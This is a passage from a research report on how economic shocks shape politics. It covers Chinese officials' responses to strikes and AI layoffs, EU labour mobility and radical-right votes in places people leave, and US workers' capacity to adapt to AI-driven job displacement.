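Strikes affected government even without elections. Where exports had fallen more, local leaders emphasised "maintaining social stability" more in their annual reports, and their governments spent more on both public security and social programmes. Richer local governments leaned more towards social spending. Strikes rose less where governments had spent more on public security beforehand, although heavy policing may have prevented reports of strikes as well as strikes themselves.

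The central government held local Communist Party leaders responsible for strikes. It was more likely to replace a prefecture's party secretary if strikes there rose more than the fall in exports would predict. The journal version, Campante, Chor and Li (2023), reports the same pattern. Younger secretaries, who had more of their careers ahead of them, increased spending more.

Workers did not necessarily benefit from this attention. Police made arrests in 1,415 of the 5,156 strikes and protests recorded from 2012 to 2015, while 396 ended in mediation or negotiation without arrests. Most records do not describe the outcome, so the data do not show how often protests succeeded. An official can reduce strikes by paying workers what they are owed or by stopping them from gathering, and either approach may protect his job.

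### Courts and officials respond to AI

In 2026 the government began to address job losses from AI before research had documented any comparable wave of strikes. *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a widely noticed court ruling that a company had illegally dismissed an employee whose job AI had taken over. In August, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reported that workers remained vulnerable because top leaders were pushing companies to adopt AI in a sluggish economy. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that courts were also hearing more AI cases of other kinds, and that the State Council said in May it was working on comprehensive legislation.

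On 10 October a vice-minister of human resources announced an initiative on employment and AI, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). Guidelines from the State Council's General Office followed on 23 October and set 18 tasks, including a system for assessing the employment risks of adopting AI and early warnings of job losses, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

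Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* describes instructions to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous, and to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labour-intensive industries. The guidelines encourage companies to warn affected employees before using AI on a large scale and to help them move into new roles. They also call for training for migrant workers and others, and for full, prompt payment of unemployment benefits to people who qualify.

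This is a change of emphasis for a government that spent years urging factories to replace workers with machines. In 2023 Guangdong announced at least 100 billion yuan for upgrading factory technology by 2027, so local officials have money to spend on automation and instructions to limit its effects on jobs. They may follow the instructions more closely where layoffs risk causing strikes, given how the central government has treated party secretaries.

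The new protections will probably help some workers more than others. A ban on dismissing people because of AI is most useful to workers with formal contracts, which migrants have been less likely to hold. Workers in informal jobs often do not qualify for unemployment benefits, although the guidelines promise better social security for flexible workers. The protections could even widen the gap in fear that Wu and Sun found, by giving locals more to lose. They also do little for people looking for their first job, who have no dismissal to challenge in court if a factory leaves vacancies unfilled, as some in Guangdong did.

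## Free movement in the European Union: relief for workers, votes in the places they leave

European Union law takes the opposite approach to China's household registration. Article 45 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives workers the right to move freely (CEC European Managers, *Building the Union of Skills*). A Romanian can take a job in Germany without a visa, and Germany must treat her like its own nationals in hiring, working conditions, and social and tax advantages, subject to some preconditions. Because the EU has removed most of the legal barriers to movement that governments control, it is a useful place to study who leaves and how people vote in the places that lose and gain workers.

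### Who moves, and what still gets in the way

In 2023, 10.1 million working-age EU citizens lived in a member state other than their own, or 13.9 million counting all ages (Visconti and Kyriazi, *Emigration as an Electoral Issue*, 2026). The working-age group made up 3.9% of the total, and Romania, Poland and Italy sent the most (summary by Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, *Annual Report on Labour Mobility in the EU 2025*, 2026). The share of working-age people born in one member state and living in another rose from about 4% in 2014 to 4.4% in 2024, while the share born outside the EU rose from about 8% to more than 12% (Kiss, Maldonado and colleagues, *Migration, Mobility and the EU Labour Market Recent Developments*).

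About 950,000 people, roughly 0.4% of the working-age population, move to another EU member state each year, according to *Fair Labour Mobility Must Mean Fair for Workers* (Zwysen, 2026). By comparison, about 2.1% of Americans changed state in 2024. The comparison slightly overstates how much more mobile Americans are, because a typical member state has more people than a typical American state and so more jobs within its borders. Many EU moves are temporary. Around 759,000 people returned to their home country in the latest annual count, about four for every five who left.

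More than a quarter of China's people live away from where they are registered, despite the hukou system's restrictions, while only about 3% of EU citizens live in another member state. The Chinese figure includes moves within a province, and a migrant from Sichuan to Guangdong can read the language there. Still, a large pay gap within one country evidently does more to get people moving than the legal right to move.

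Zwysen, a researcher who thinks movers get too little protection, lists obstacles that remain despite the legal right to move. Movers face language and cultural barriers, and housing costs are another obstacle. Employers discount or distrust their qualifications, and movers lack the friends and former colleagues who help people find good jobs. Those from central and eastern Europe in particular tend to do low-quality work for which they are overqualified.

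Workers can lose most of the gain from moving if employers abroad do not accept their qualifications. Suppose a Romanian technician earns €900 a month at home and could earn €3,000 as a technician in Germany, where her rent would be €600 higher. She would gain €1,500 a month by moving. If German employers do not accept her certificate and she works in a warehouse for €2,000, she gains only €500. That may be too little to leave her family for, and she would also lose her occupation. The nurse who could find work in almost any American town also needs formal recognition abroad, because nursing is a regulated profession.

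By law, workers who move within the EU keep their social security rights, but they often struggle to prove them. In September 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a Fair Labour Mobility package to deal with both this paperwork and the recognition of qualifications. The package contains five pieces of legislation, according to EUbusiness' *EU pushes simpler rules, effective enforcement for fair labour mobility* (2026). One would create a digital social security pass, starting with the document that shows which country insures a worker whose employer has sent her abroad temporarily. Others would make qualifications comparable across countries, speed up recognition in regulated professions and strengthen the European Labour Authority, which helps national inspectors work together.

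The package would take effect in stages, up to three years after adoption. The Commission estimates its benefits at €6 billion by 2040, shared among workers, companies and governments. Spread over 14 years and 10.1 million movers, that comes to about €42 per mover per year. The package would remove a minor inconvenience but leave larger obstacles, such as high rents and not speaking German.

### How much leaving helped

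The euro-area crisis after 2009 tested how well free movement relieves workers in a slump. Countries that share a currency cannot devalue to make their exports cheaper, so when one of them is in a slump, its workers have to accept lower pay, stay unemployed for longer or leave. Visconti and Kyriazi write that emigration from southern Europe rose sharply after the crisis and stayed high.

A rough calculation suggests that departures from EU countries still could not have offset job losses as much as migration did in Blanchard and Katz's American states. In a country with 10 million working-age adults that loses 600,000 jobs, Blanchard and Katz's main first-year rate of 65 departures per 100 lost jobs would mean 390,000 people leaving, or 3.9% of working-age adults. Their lower rate of 40 would mean 240,000, or 2.4%. Departures would have to run at six to ten times the usual EU rate, even before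 allowing for people who come home. The gap with the United States may be smaller today if, as some researchers think, Americans now move less in response to job losses.

Economists at the Commission have measured the response more directly. In *Labour mobility and labour market adjustment in the EU* (2014), Arpaia, Kiss and colleagues applied Blanchard and Katz's method to Europe and found that EU membership raises mobility significantly, but that sharing the euro does not by itself do so. In a January 2026 paper, Kiss and colleagues used gravity equations, which predict migration between two countries from factors such as their size, distance and economic conditions. Their results suggest that movement within the EU has become better able to offset local slumps over the past decade.

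The effect on people who stay is harder to establish. When eight central and eastern European countries joined in 2004, many of their young workers went west. A bricklayer in a Polish town should be able to ask for higher pay once a fifth of the local bricklayers have left for Ireland, but a site manager there may have less work because she cannot find bricklayers. Pay should therefore have risen most for the workers who most resembled those who left. Wages in the new member states did rise quickly after 2004, but foreign investment and exports were growing too, so the rise alone does not show how much emigration contributed.

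Visconti and Kyriazi write that emigration reduces unemployment in the sending countries and brings in money from migrants abroad, but also causes skill shortages and gaps in public budgets. They cite Waltraud Schelkle's argument that free movement can redistribute from poorer regions to richer ones. A country that pays for a doctor's training loses her future taxes if she leaves, much as Chinese villages bear the cost of raising workers for the coastal cities. The people who stay bear these costs, and the political effects begin with them.

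### Departures and votes in Sweden

Political scientists who study populism have written far more about immigration than emigration. Of 2,427 article abstracts on populism published from 2004 to 2018, 173 mentioned immigration and 3 mentioned emigration, according to *Emigration and Radical Right Populism* (Dancygier, Dehdari and colleagues 2022), a working paper that later appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science*. The paper examines whether the populist radical right benefits when people leave for another country or another part of their own. Other researchers have linked the populist radical right's gains in Western Europe to robots.

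They first compared votes across 28 European countries in the mid-2010s with net migration between 2000 and 2016. Radical right parties did better where more people had left than arrived, and the pattern held after controlling for economic trends. But a county that loses 5,000 young locals and gains 5,000 foreigners records zero net migration. The parties also did better in places that had gained many people, according to Immigration Policy Lab's *Migration is Driving Support For the Radical Right* (2024), a summary of the same research. The European comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of departures from that of arrivals.

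Sweden keeps better records. Its population register shows where every legal resident lives, so the researchers could count how many people had left each of the country's 290 municipalities between one general election and the next, from 2002 to 2018. They matched these counts to results from about 5,800 voting precincts, which have close to 1,200 eligible voters each. Their main equation is

y_it = α_i + α_t + δ D_mt + ε_it

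where y_it is the vote share of the Sweden Democrats, the country's populist radical right party, in precinct i at election t. D_mt is the number of people per 100 residents who have left the surrounding municipality since the previous election. The term α_i removes everything about a precinct that stays the same, such as being near a university, and α_t removes everything that affected the whole country in an election year. What remains is whether the party gained more than usual where more people than usual had left.

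One more departure per 100 residents raised the party's vote share by 0.41 percentage points, or 0.44 with controls for unemployment, income, inequality, age, sex and arrivals. That increase in departures equals 330 more people leaving an average municipality of 33,000, and it gave the party about five more votes in an average precinct. The effect is sizeable because the party's average share over the period was only about 8%. Arrivals had no clear effect.

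The Sweden Democrats rose from under 2% of the national vote in 2002 to more than 17% in 2018. The α_t term removes the rise common to all places, so the estimate can help explain why the party did better in some places than in others, but is little help in explaining why it grew everywhere.

Departures are not random. A closing factory, for example, could both drive people away and anger those who stay. The controls did not change the result much, though the unemployment measure is blunt because it counts every adult without a job, including pensioners and students. Places where departures were about to rise had not already been moving towards the party, which also counts against the idea that its success drove people out. A hidden cause would have to be about six times as strong as the unemployment measure to reduce the estimate to zero. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain,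 but there is not much doubt about its direction.

### Why the remaining voters moved right

People who leave are younger, better educated and less attached to home, and few of them vote for the radical right. Their departure could therefore raise the party's vote share even if nobody who stayed changed their vote. The researchers tested this with surveys of 18,714 people from 2017 to 2020, linked to the register, comparing people who had changed municipality in the past four years with those who had not.

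The survey can be used for a rough estimate, not included in the paper, of how much emigration changes a party's vote share. If 1% of voters leave and their support for a party is 2.6 points lower than that of the voters who stay, the party's share rises by about 1% of 2.6, or 0.03 points. The last column of the table gives this estimate for five parties.

| Party | Effect of one more departure per 100 residents (points) | Support among movers minus stayers (points) | Effect expected from composition alone (points) |
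|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden Democrats | +0.41 | −2.6 | +0.03 |
| Social Democrats | −0.73 | −6.4 | +0.06 |
| Moderates (conservative) | +0.30 | +2.3 | −0.02 |
| Greens | +0.21 | +2.0 | −0.02 |
| Left Party | +0.04 (not distinguishable from zero) | +3.9 | −0.04 |

On these figures, composition accounts for well under a tenth of the Sweden Democrats' gain. The calculation is crude because the survey reached people after they had moved, and city life may have changed their views. But even if movers had been 10 points less favourable to the party when they left, composition would explain only about a quarter of its gain, and newcomers, who are also movers, would have offset part of that.

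The Social Democrats' losses are the clearest sign that remaining voters changed their minds. The party's supporters are the least likely to move, so departures alone should have raised its share of the vote. Instead, it lost 0.73 percentage points for each extra departure per 100 residents, more than the Sweden Democrats gained. Turnout did not change.

Other tests point the same way:

- Departures from the wider municipality raised the party's share by 0.37 points even after allowing for departures from the precinct itself, which added only 0.07. People reacted although their own neighbours had stayed.
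- The effect was about 0.7 points in municipalities with low or medium population density and zero in dense ones. A village school or a bus line closes when a few families go, whereas a city hardly notices.
- Departures of Swedish citizens helped the party and departures of non-citizens did not, so voters were not rewarding it for driving immigrants away.

Only departures of high earners were associated with gains for the party. This fits either account, because high earners rarely vote for the party and pay a large share of local taxes.

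Residents complained mostly about services. In annual surveys covering more than 90% of municipalities, satisfaction with local services fell as departures rose. Of 366 newspaper articles about local out-migration and politics, 59% mentioned worse public services, 60% housing and 48% a lack of jobs. Only 9% mentioned the arrival of immigrants, although the Sweden Democrats are best known for opposing immigration.

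The researchers also interviewed 12 officials from the two parties. A former Social Democratic minister for rural affairs quoted a mayor who spoke of "collective depression" in a municipality that had shrunk from 15,000 people to 6,000. He also joked that "Every time someone hits a pothole, the Sweden Democrats gain five votes." A former mayor from his party pointed out that seats in parliament follow people to the cities, so a shrinking district loses political influence as well as bus services. These interviews are weaker evidence than the precinct results, because there were only 12 and politicians have their own reasons for blaming a defeat on poor local services.

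Some of the people who stayed surely did so by choice and others because they could not leave, but the data do not separate the two groups. The harm also reached people with secure jobs or pensions. A retired teacher in a shrinking town, for example, may have lost her clinic.

### Where the pattern holds and where it does not

The Swedish result can be reconciled with Flaherty's finding that NAFTA's political effect faded faster in counties that more people left. After a factory closes, each departure reduces competition for the remaining jobs, which may calm people within a few years. But when residents, often the best-paid ones, keep leaving for decades, the tax base shrinks and local shops lose customers. A town could experience both effects in turn.

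Junghyun Lim also found that emigration helps the radical right, in seven countries of central and eastern Europe. Her more cultural explanation is that people left behind worry about whether their community's values will survive, and hear fewer opposing views once the more cosmopolitan residents have gone. Dancygier and colleagues object that her regions are so large that it is difficult to identify the effect of departures, or to tell whether votes shifted because of who left or because those who stayed changed their minds.

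For Italy, they cite research by Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri to support the first step of the argument, that the people left behind are less educated and more rooted. Italian evidence also suggests that populism in turn leads people to leave. A study by Bellodi and others found that exposure to populism increased outflows from Italian municipalities, particularly of young and highly educated people from small towns. *Migrants' Self-Selection and the Vicious Circle of Right-Wing Populism* (Docquier and Vasilakis, 2024) describes that study and reports a similar pattern across 55 countries and 628 elections. A one-standard-deviation rise in right-wing populism increased the emigration of educated people by 10% to 15% and did not change that of less educated people.

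If so, departures and radical right votes could reinforce each other. But the international estimate uses economic shocks in countries with a far-right past to predict when populism rises, and those shocks may make graduates leave whatever the politics. In Sweden, future departures were unrelated to current votes, which does not suggest a strong feedback loop, at least within a country.

Elsewhere the link between departures and the radical right is weaker or absent. In the Netherlands, van Leeuwen and colleagues found that populists did not win more votes in areas where the population was falling or expected to fall. In Spain, Sánchez-García and colleagues found that depopulation had helped mainstream parties as much as the radical right, and that the Conservatives had gained in regions left behind. Visconti and Kyriazi, who summarise both studies, also surveyed people in 2021 in nine countries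 that many people leave, including Poland, Romania, Greece and Italy. People who worried about emigration were not systematically more likely to support the radical right across the nine countries, though in some they seemed to be.

Worry about emigration reduced support for governing parties, but only among people with high political trust. This is surprising given the Swedish interviews, which describe voters who felt abandoned and had stopped trusting the established parties. People with little trust may already have turned against the government for other reasons, so a further worry made no difference. The survey also measures worry about emigration, which is different from living in a place that people are leaving. A Warsaw resident can worry about emigration without living in a town that is emptying, and a villager can miss the closed school without thinking of emigration as a political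 issue. Visconti and Kyriazi argue that it becomes one only when politicians make it one, and that any party able to do so may benefit.

### When emigration helped the left

Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz studied Sweden's mass emigration to America before the First World War and found that it strengthened unions and the left. But a century later, departures were reducing the Social Democrats' vote in the same country.

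The economic position of those who stay has probably changed since 1900. A farm labourer then had few public services to lose when his neighbour sailed for Minnesota, and he gained bargaining power because his employer knew he might follow. In Clark and colleagues' model, complaints likewise carry weight because the person complaining could leave. When a young engineer leaves a northern Swedish town today, the care worker who stays gains no such bargaining power, and her employer is likely to be the municipality, which has just lost a taxpayer.

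Voting rights had also changed. Before the First World War most Swedish workers had little or no voting power, and Dancygier and colleagues place Karadja and Prawitz's work among studies of autocracies and young democracies. Workers who could not vote had reason to organise, while later generations could express the same discontent by voting.

The two results may also be more alike than they look, because in both periods emigration hurt those in power and helped a challenger. In 1900 the Social Democrats were outsiders challenging the people who ran the country. By 2002 they had governed for most of the previous 70 years, and in many shrinking towns they were the local establishment. Visconti and Kyriazi's finding about governing parties is consistent with this reading. This reading does not explain Hirschman's Italian example, in which the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher,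 perhaps because the socialists' own supporters had emigrated.

Comparing the wages of those who stayed in the two periods could test these explanations. If wages rose with departures before 1914 but not after 2002, the bargaining account would gain considerable support. If they rose in both periods, the explanation would have to lie in services, voting rights or the position of the parties.

### Britain and the arrivals after 2004

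Free movement also changed politics in the places people went to. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets at once to workers from the countries that joined the EU in 2004. The other older member states kept temporary limits, which most dropped between 2006 and 2009 and Germany and Austria kept until 2011. In the first years, people who might otherwise have spread across fifteen countries had far fewer to choose from, and many went to Britain. In June 2016 Britain voted by 52% to 48% to leave the EU, after a campaign in which control of immigration was a central theme.

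Arrivals could hardly have produced that result by changing the makeup of the electorate, since most EU citizens living in Britain could not vote in the referendum. Any effect had to come through British voters changing their minds or turning out when they otherwise would not have. Docquier and Vasilakis list British research by Becker, Fetzer and others among many studies, from the United States to Denmark, in which inflows of immigrants raised votes for nationalist parties in the places they entered. Dancygier and colleagues consider the evidence in this literature mixed, and they found no effect of arrivals in Sweden. However, their count of arrivals includes people who moved within Sweden as well as people from abroad.

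The skill mix of immigration seems to affect voting as much as its size. In research that Docquier and Vasilakis cite, the arrival of less educated immigrants moved votes from left-wing to right-wing populists, while educated immigrants tended to reduce right-wing populism. Docquier and Rapoport also stress both size and skill mix in *Immigration and Right-Wing Populism* (2024). Eastern Europeans in Britain are hard to classify by skill, because a local worker packing vegetables beside a Polish graduate would see someone competing for a low-paid job. If voters respond to immigrants' jobs rather than their education, better recognition of qualifications might make free movement less unpopular as well as better for the movers.

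Comparisons between towns can also mislead, because politics affects where immigrants live. In French towns that narrowly elected a left-wing mayor, the immigrant share was 1.5 percentage points higher six years later than in towns that narrowly elected a right-wing one, mostly because of public housing. Mayors from the anti-immigrant Northern League discouraged immigrants from settling in northern Italy. If a town has few immigrants partly because it votes for the right, a simple comparison would understate any backlash against immigration.

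Brexit ended free movement between Britain and the EU at the start of 2021. Romanians lost one of their main destinations, and British workers lost the automatic right to work in any member state except Ireland. Migration had given many eastern Europeans a way out of unemployment, but part of the political backlash appeared in a country where they could not vote. Using mobility to reduce backlash in declining places therefore also depends on voters in the places that receive the movers, who can end that mobility.

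### The freedom to stay

In a 2024 report for EU leaders on the future of the single market, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta argued that the freedom to move should be matched by a freedom to stay, so that people leave home because they want to and not because the jobs and services have gone. For a Bulgarian district that has lost its young people, the problem is too much movement, whereas economists have tended to think Europe has too little.

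The Commission took up the idea as a "Right to Stay" strategy. Raffaele Fitto, the commissioner for regional policy, launched the work on 6 May 2026 at an event in which Letta took part (SGI Europe, 2026). The Cypriot finance minister said there that mobility must be "a choice, not a necessity" (Eunews, 2026). The Commission extended the deadline for public comments to 12 June (European Commission, 2026).

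About 149 million people, a third of all Europeans, live in regions whose population has shrunk in the past 20 years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts mounting population loss with €220b strategy and 'Right to Stay'* (2026). Population is projected to fall in 836 of the EU's 1,165 regions between 2025 and 2050, according to EUalive's *EU prepares strategy to help depopulated regions keep their working force* (2026). Deaths already exceed births in most regions, so many would shrink even if nobody left.

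By early December 2026 the Commission had not adopted a strategy. In August Fitto promised one by the end of the year or in the first months of 2027, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* (2026). In November, *Fitto at Unical* (John, 2026) reported that he would present it at the end of January. The strategy's stated priorities are jobs, education, public services, and transport and digital links. It would not restrict anyone's right to move.

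The money would come mainly from the next seven-year EU budget. Fitto has tied the strategy to a proposal to merge funds for regions, farming, fisheries, migration and security into one plan per country, with more freedom for governments to decide how to spend them. That freedom could work against shrinking regions, because a government that wants faster growth will often find it in the capital city. The current budget includes €220 billion of regional funds for 2021 to 2027. When governments and regions could move some of it to new priorities, they moved €34.6 billion, including €15.2 billion to competitiveness.

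The Swedish evidence gives some support for spending on services, since complaints about schools, clinics and buses came up far more often than immigration. In their 2026 summary of the research, Dancygier and colleagues suggest that centre-left parties would gain more by defending public services outside the cities than by copying the radical right on immigration. They also think the radical right may lose its appeal once it governs shrinking towns, because it cannot easily reverse the departures either.

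There is little evidence that such spending wins back votes. Sweden's Social Democratic government, which took office in 2014, subsidised village shops and petrol stations and extended fast internet, but the Sweden Democrats' vote share still rose from almost 13% to more than 17% at the next election. The former rural affairs minister thought that regaining trust would take longer than one or two terms. Spending may have slowed the party's rise in the places that received it, but nobody has compared them with similar places that did not.

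## How easily workers exposed to AI could move, and what voters ask for

The right or the money to move helps a displaced worker only if another place has work she can do. Imports and robots hit factory towns hardest, so a laid-off worker could at least look elsewhere. AI affects office work, which every city has, so office workers' exit options depend less on where they live than on their savings, their skills and how many similar jobs remain.

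### Scoring how well workers could cope

Measures of exposure to AI estimate how much of a job's work a model could help with. They do not show what would happen to someone who lost that job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce, on what they call adaptive capacity: how well workers could get through a job loss without heavy costs. The index has four components:

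- Savings: the median worker's wealth, excluding equity in a home, business or vehicle, and after subtracting unsecured debt.
- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other jobs.
- Density: the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The skills component for occupation i is

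T_i = Σ [E_j × s_ij × (1 + g_j)] / Σ [E_j × (1 + g_j)], summed over all occupations j,

where E_j is employment in occupation j, s_ij is the similarity between the two jobs' skills and g_j is the growth that the government projects for occupation j by 2034. Suppose a clerk could go into one of two occupations. The first has 3 million workers, a similarity of 0.9 and a projected decline of 10%. The second has 1 million workers, a similarity of 0.6 and projected growth of 20%. Her score is (2.43 + 0.72) / (2.7 + 1.2), or about 0.81.

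Manning and Aguirre then measure each of the four components in standard deviations from the average occupation and take the mean. An occupation that is one standard deviation worse than average on savings, half a standard deviation worse on skills, average on density and one standard deviation worse on age gets −0.625. They convert this into a percentile, so a score of 14 means that workers in the occupation are better placed than 14% of American workers.

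Some evidence supports each component. Among people who lost jobs in the United States, those aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. Workers whose skills were 10 points more transferable lost 1% to 4% less in earnings. In Sweden, displaced workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more than those in dense ones. People with savings can search for longer and cut their spending less, but most studies find that savings do little to raise pay in the next job.

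### Who scores low, and where they live

Manning and Aguirre combined the index with ratings of how many of each occupation's tasks a GPT-4-class model could help people do in half the time. The most exposed quarter of the workforce is 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million work in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, those figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million, so the most exposed workers tend to have more adaptive capacity than average.

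| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (excluding legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries and assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
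| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

The first three occupations account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers. About 86% of the 6.1 million are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings Institution summary by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026).

Manning and Aguirre give a much lower figure, 3.3 million vulnerable workers in 300 occupations, in the abstract on the web page for their chapter in a book on the economics of transformative AI. The chapter's full text, dated 9 January 2026, gives 6.1 million, as do the working paper and the Brookings summary published later that month. The undated abstract probably comes from an earlier draft, so 6.1 million is the better figure. Still, the gap is a warning that the total depends heavily on where the cut-off falls. General office clerks are at the 22nd percentile,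 so a small change in method that lifted them past the 25th would cut the count by 2.5 million.

These workers make up between 2.4% and 6.9% of all workers in each of 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, and between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten of them. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, in small state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, and in small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. San Jose, at 2.9%, and Seattle, at 3.1%, are below the average of 3.9%. Big cities still have the largest number of vulnerable workers because they have the most workers.

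### What the index leaves out

Manning and Aguirre's index does not measure geographic mobility. Its density component measures how many jobs are near a worker's home, which matters most to someone who stays. The index leaves out rents in other cities, licences that aren't valid in other states, mortgage rates and parents who live nearby. Its measure of ready cash sensibly excludes home equity, but this omits a common reason for staying put. Homeowners in Koşar and colleagues' survey had higher moving costs than other respondents.

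The index also leaves out partners' jobs. A secretary whose husband would lose pay by moving may be better off staying, but she would get the same score if she were single.

Scores also apply to occupations, not individual workers. In an example from Manning and colleagues, a 30-year-old computer network architect with varied experience in San Francisco gets the same high score as a 56-year-old in the same occupation who has spent a career at a small company in a smaller market. Weighting the four components equally is another simplification, although the broad pattern holds when Manning and Aguirre vary the method.

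A worker with a high score can still lose a lot of pay after a layoff. Research that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school, because graduates lost more of the value of training specific to their old employer. Swedish evidence, however, shows smaller losses for better-educated workers. A professional with savings may avoid hardship but still take a large pay cut, and a fall in pay or status can be enough to change how she votes.

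### Fewer places to escape to

Professionals are exposed to AI, and they moved more readily than other workers after robots arrived. Their mobility would help them if AI cut jobs in one city while employers elsewhere kept hiring. Suppose an analyst loses a job paying $100,000 and the best alternative nearby pays $70,000. If firms in another city still hire analysts at $110,000 and rent there costs $8,000 more, she gains $32,000 a year by moving. If AI has reduced demand there too and her best offer is $78,000, she gains nothing by moving, so she has lost her exit option even though she is as mobile as before.

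The same problem applies to changing occupation. A secretary's skills are close to those of a receptionist or a payroll clerk, which raises her score on the index, but AI can do much of the work in all three jobs. Manning and colleagues warn that their evidence comes mainly from localised job losses, so the index is most informative when a worker loses her job while related occupations stay stable. If every occupation shrank by 20%, the top and bottom of the fraction used to calculate transferable skills would fall by the same proportion, so every score would stay the same even though there were 20% fewer jobs to move to. Manning and Aguirre also note that displaced clerks who went into child care, which has little exposure to AI, could make that occupation more crowded.

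One reason for hope is that clerical jobs are not especially concentrated in particular places, according to a research review published by Brookings, so displaced clerks might still find plenty of other work locally. Because the losses would be spread out, towns should also avoid the chain of closures, falling house prices and shrinking tax base that followed when a dominant factory shut. This argument is persuasive if AI removes 4% of a town's jobs over ten years, but much weaker if AI also reduces the other office jobs that displaced clerks would apply for.

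The politics could also differ. Flaherty argued that trade divides regions because a whole town shares the loss. If AI displaces a few thousand people in every city, no region has a particular grievance, and resentment may follow occupation or age instead. Professionals who had little reason to protest when they could leave a declining place might do so for the first time. This is only an inference from earlier shocks, and nobody can yet observe it.

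Firms may also stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. If a department of 100 clerks loses 15% of its staff each year and replaces none of them, it has about 61 left after three years without layoffs. American factories facing Chinese imports shrank partly this way. This affects the people who would have been hired, many of whom are young, have no children or mortgage, and could move anywhere. Moving doesn't help them much if firms have closed the same entry-level jobs in every city. The index does not cover them well, because it counts only a high share of older workers as a disadvantage. Studies of people who graduated in recessions suggest that a poor start can lower earnings for years.

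### What has happened to jobs so far

The evidence for this kind of slow closure is suggestive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found in 2025 that employment had fallen more for young workers in highly exposed occupations. Among older workers, exposure made little difference. Other researchers cited in the Brookings review reach different conclusions:

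- Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found, from a public household survey, that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. That survey is much smaller, so it reveals little about narrow age groups.
- Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better.

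Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Employers hired too many people in some of them during the pandemic, and many allow remote work. The review finds the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. It covers research up to early 2026, when fewer than one in five US firms used AI at all, so it is better evidence about the technology's early years than about the end of 2026.

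More recent figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the cuts that employers announce. US employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October and the highest November total since 2022 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 28% of the November cuts to AI (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*). Consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI as a reason.

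Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, more than 16 times October's number, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial portal 中财网. From January through November they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, which was 21% of all cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The eleven-month total is still only about one job for every thousand American workers.

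Employers had strong reasons to overstate the role of AI. According to the Brookings review, a chief executive looks better replacing staff with new technology than admitting to overhiring. Announcements also include plans that will take years. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, intends to cut its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation, and some of that reduction could come from not replacing people who leave. However, the count misses firms that stop recruiting without announcing it.

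The wider labour market was healthy. Announced job cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, hiring plans were 36% higher, and unemployment was 4.1% in October. AI had therefore not caused mass displacement by early December 2026, but it had become a common reason for announced cuts, and young people in exposed occupations were the most likely to have lost opportunities. In China, too, officials and courts were responding to AI layoffs before any research had shown a large rise in unemployment.

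### What people want done

The public is more worried than these losses would suggest. Battiston and colleagues surveyed Americans, Germans and Italians in late 2024 and found that 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 24% expected it to increase them. Only 24% correctly chose prediction over two wrong explanations of how systems such as ChatGPT work. When people described the effect on jobs in their own words, 37% were pessimistic, 30% did not know, 23% gave a balanced answer and 11% were optimistic.

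As with robots, most respondents wanted politicians to act but disagreed on what to do. Reading any of the invented political statements, whether optimistic or pessimistic, slightly increased support for regulating technology companies, for redistribution and for education. The pessimistic statement raised support for taxing robots compared with the optimistic one. Of the few people who signed a real petition, 52% chose one that combined support for AI with protection for workers, 36% chose the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Among the 2,991 respondents surveyed again about two months later, the statements no longer had any effect on policy preferences.

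The statements did not make respondents think their own jobs were at greater risk, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that they worried more about the economy as a whole than about themselves. In an experiment they cite, by Anelli and others, workers watched a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. They became more supportive of a tax on automation and of regulating AI, but not of ordinary redistribution. Chaudoin and Mangini's respondents, who read about layoffs at somebody else's car plant, had leaned towards redistribution when American machines replaced the workers. People may prefer compensation when others lose work and restrictions on automation when their own work is at stake, although the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

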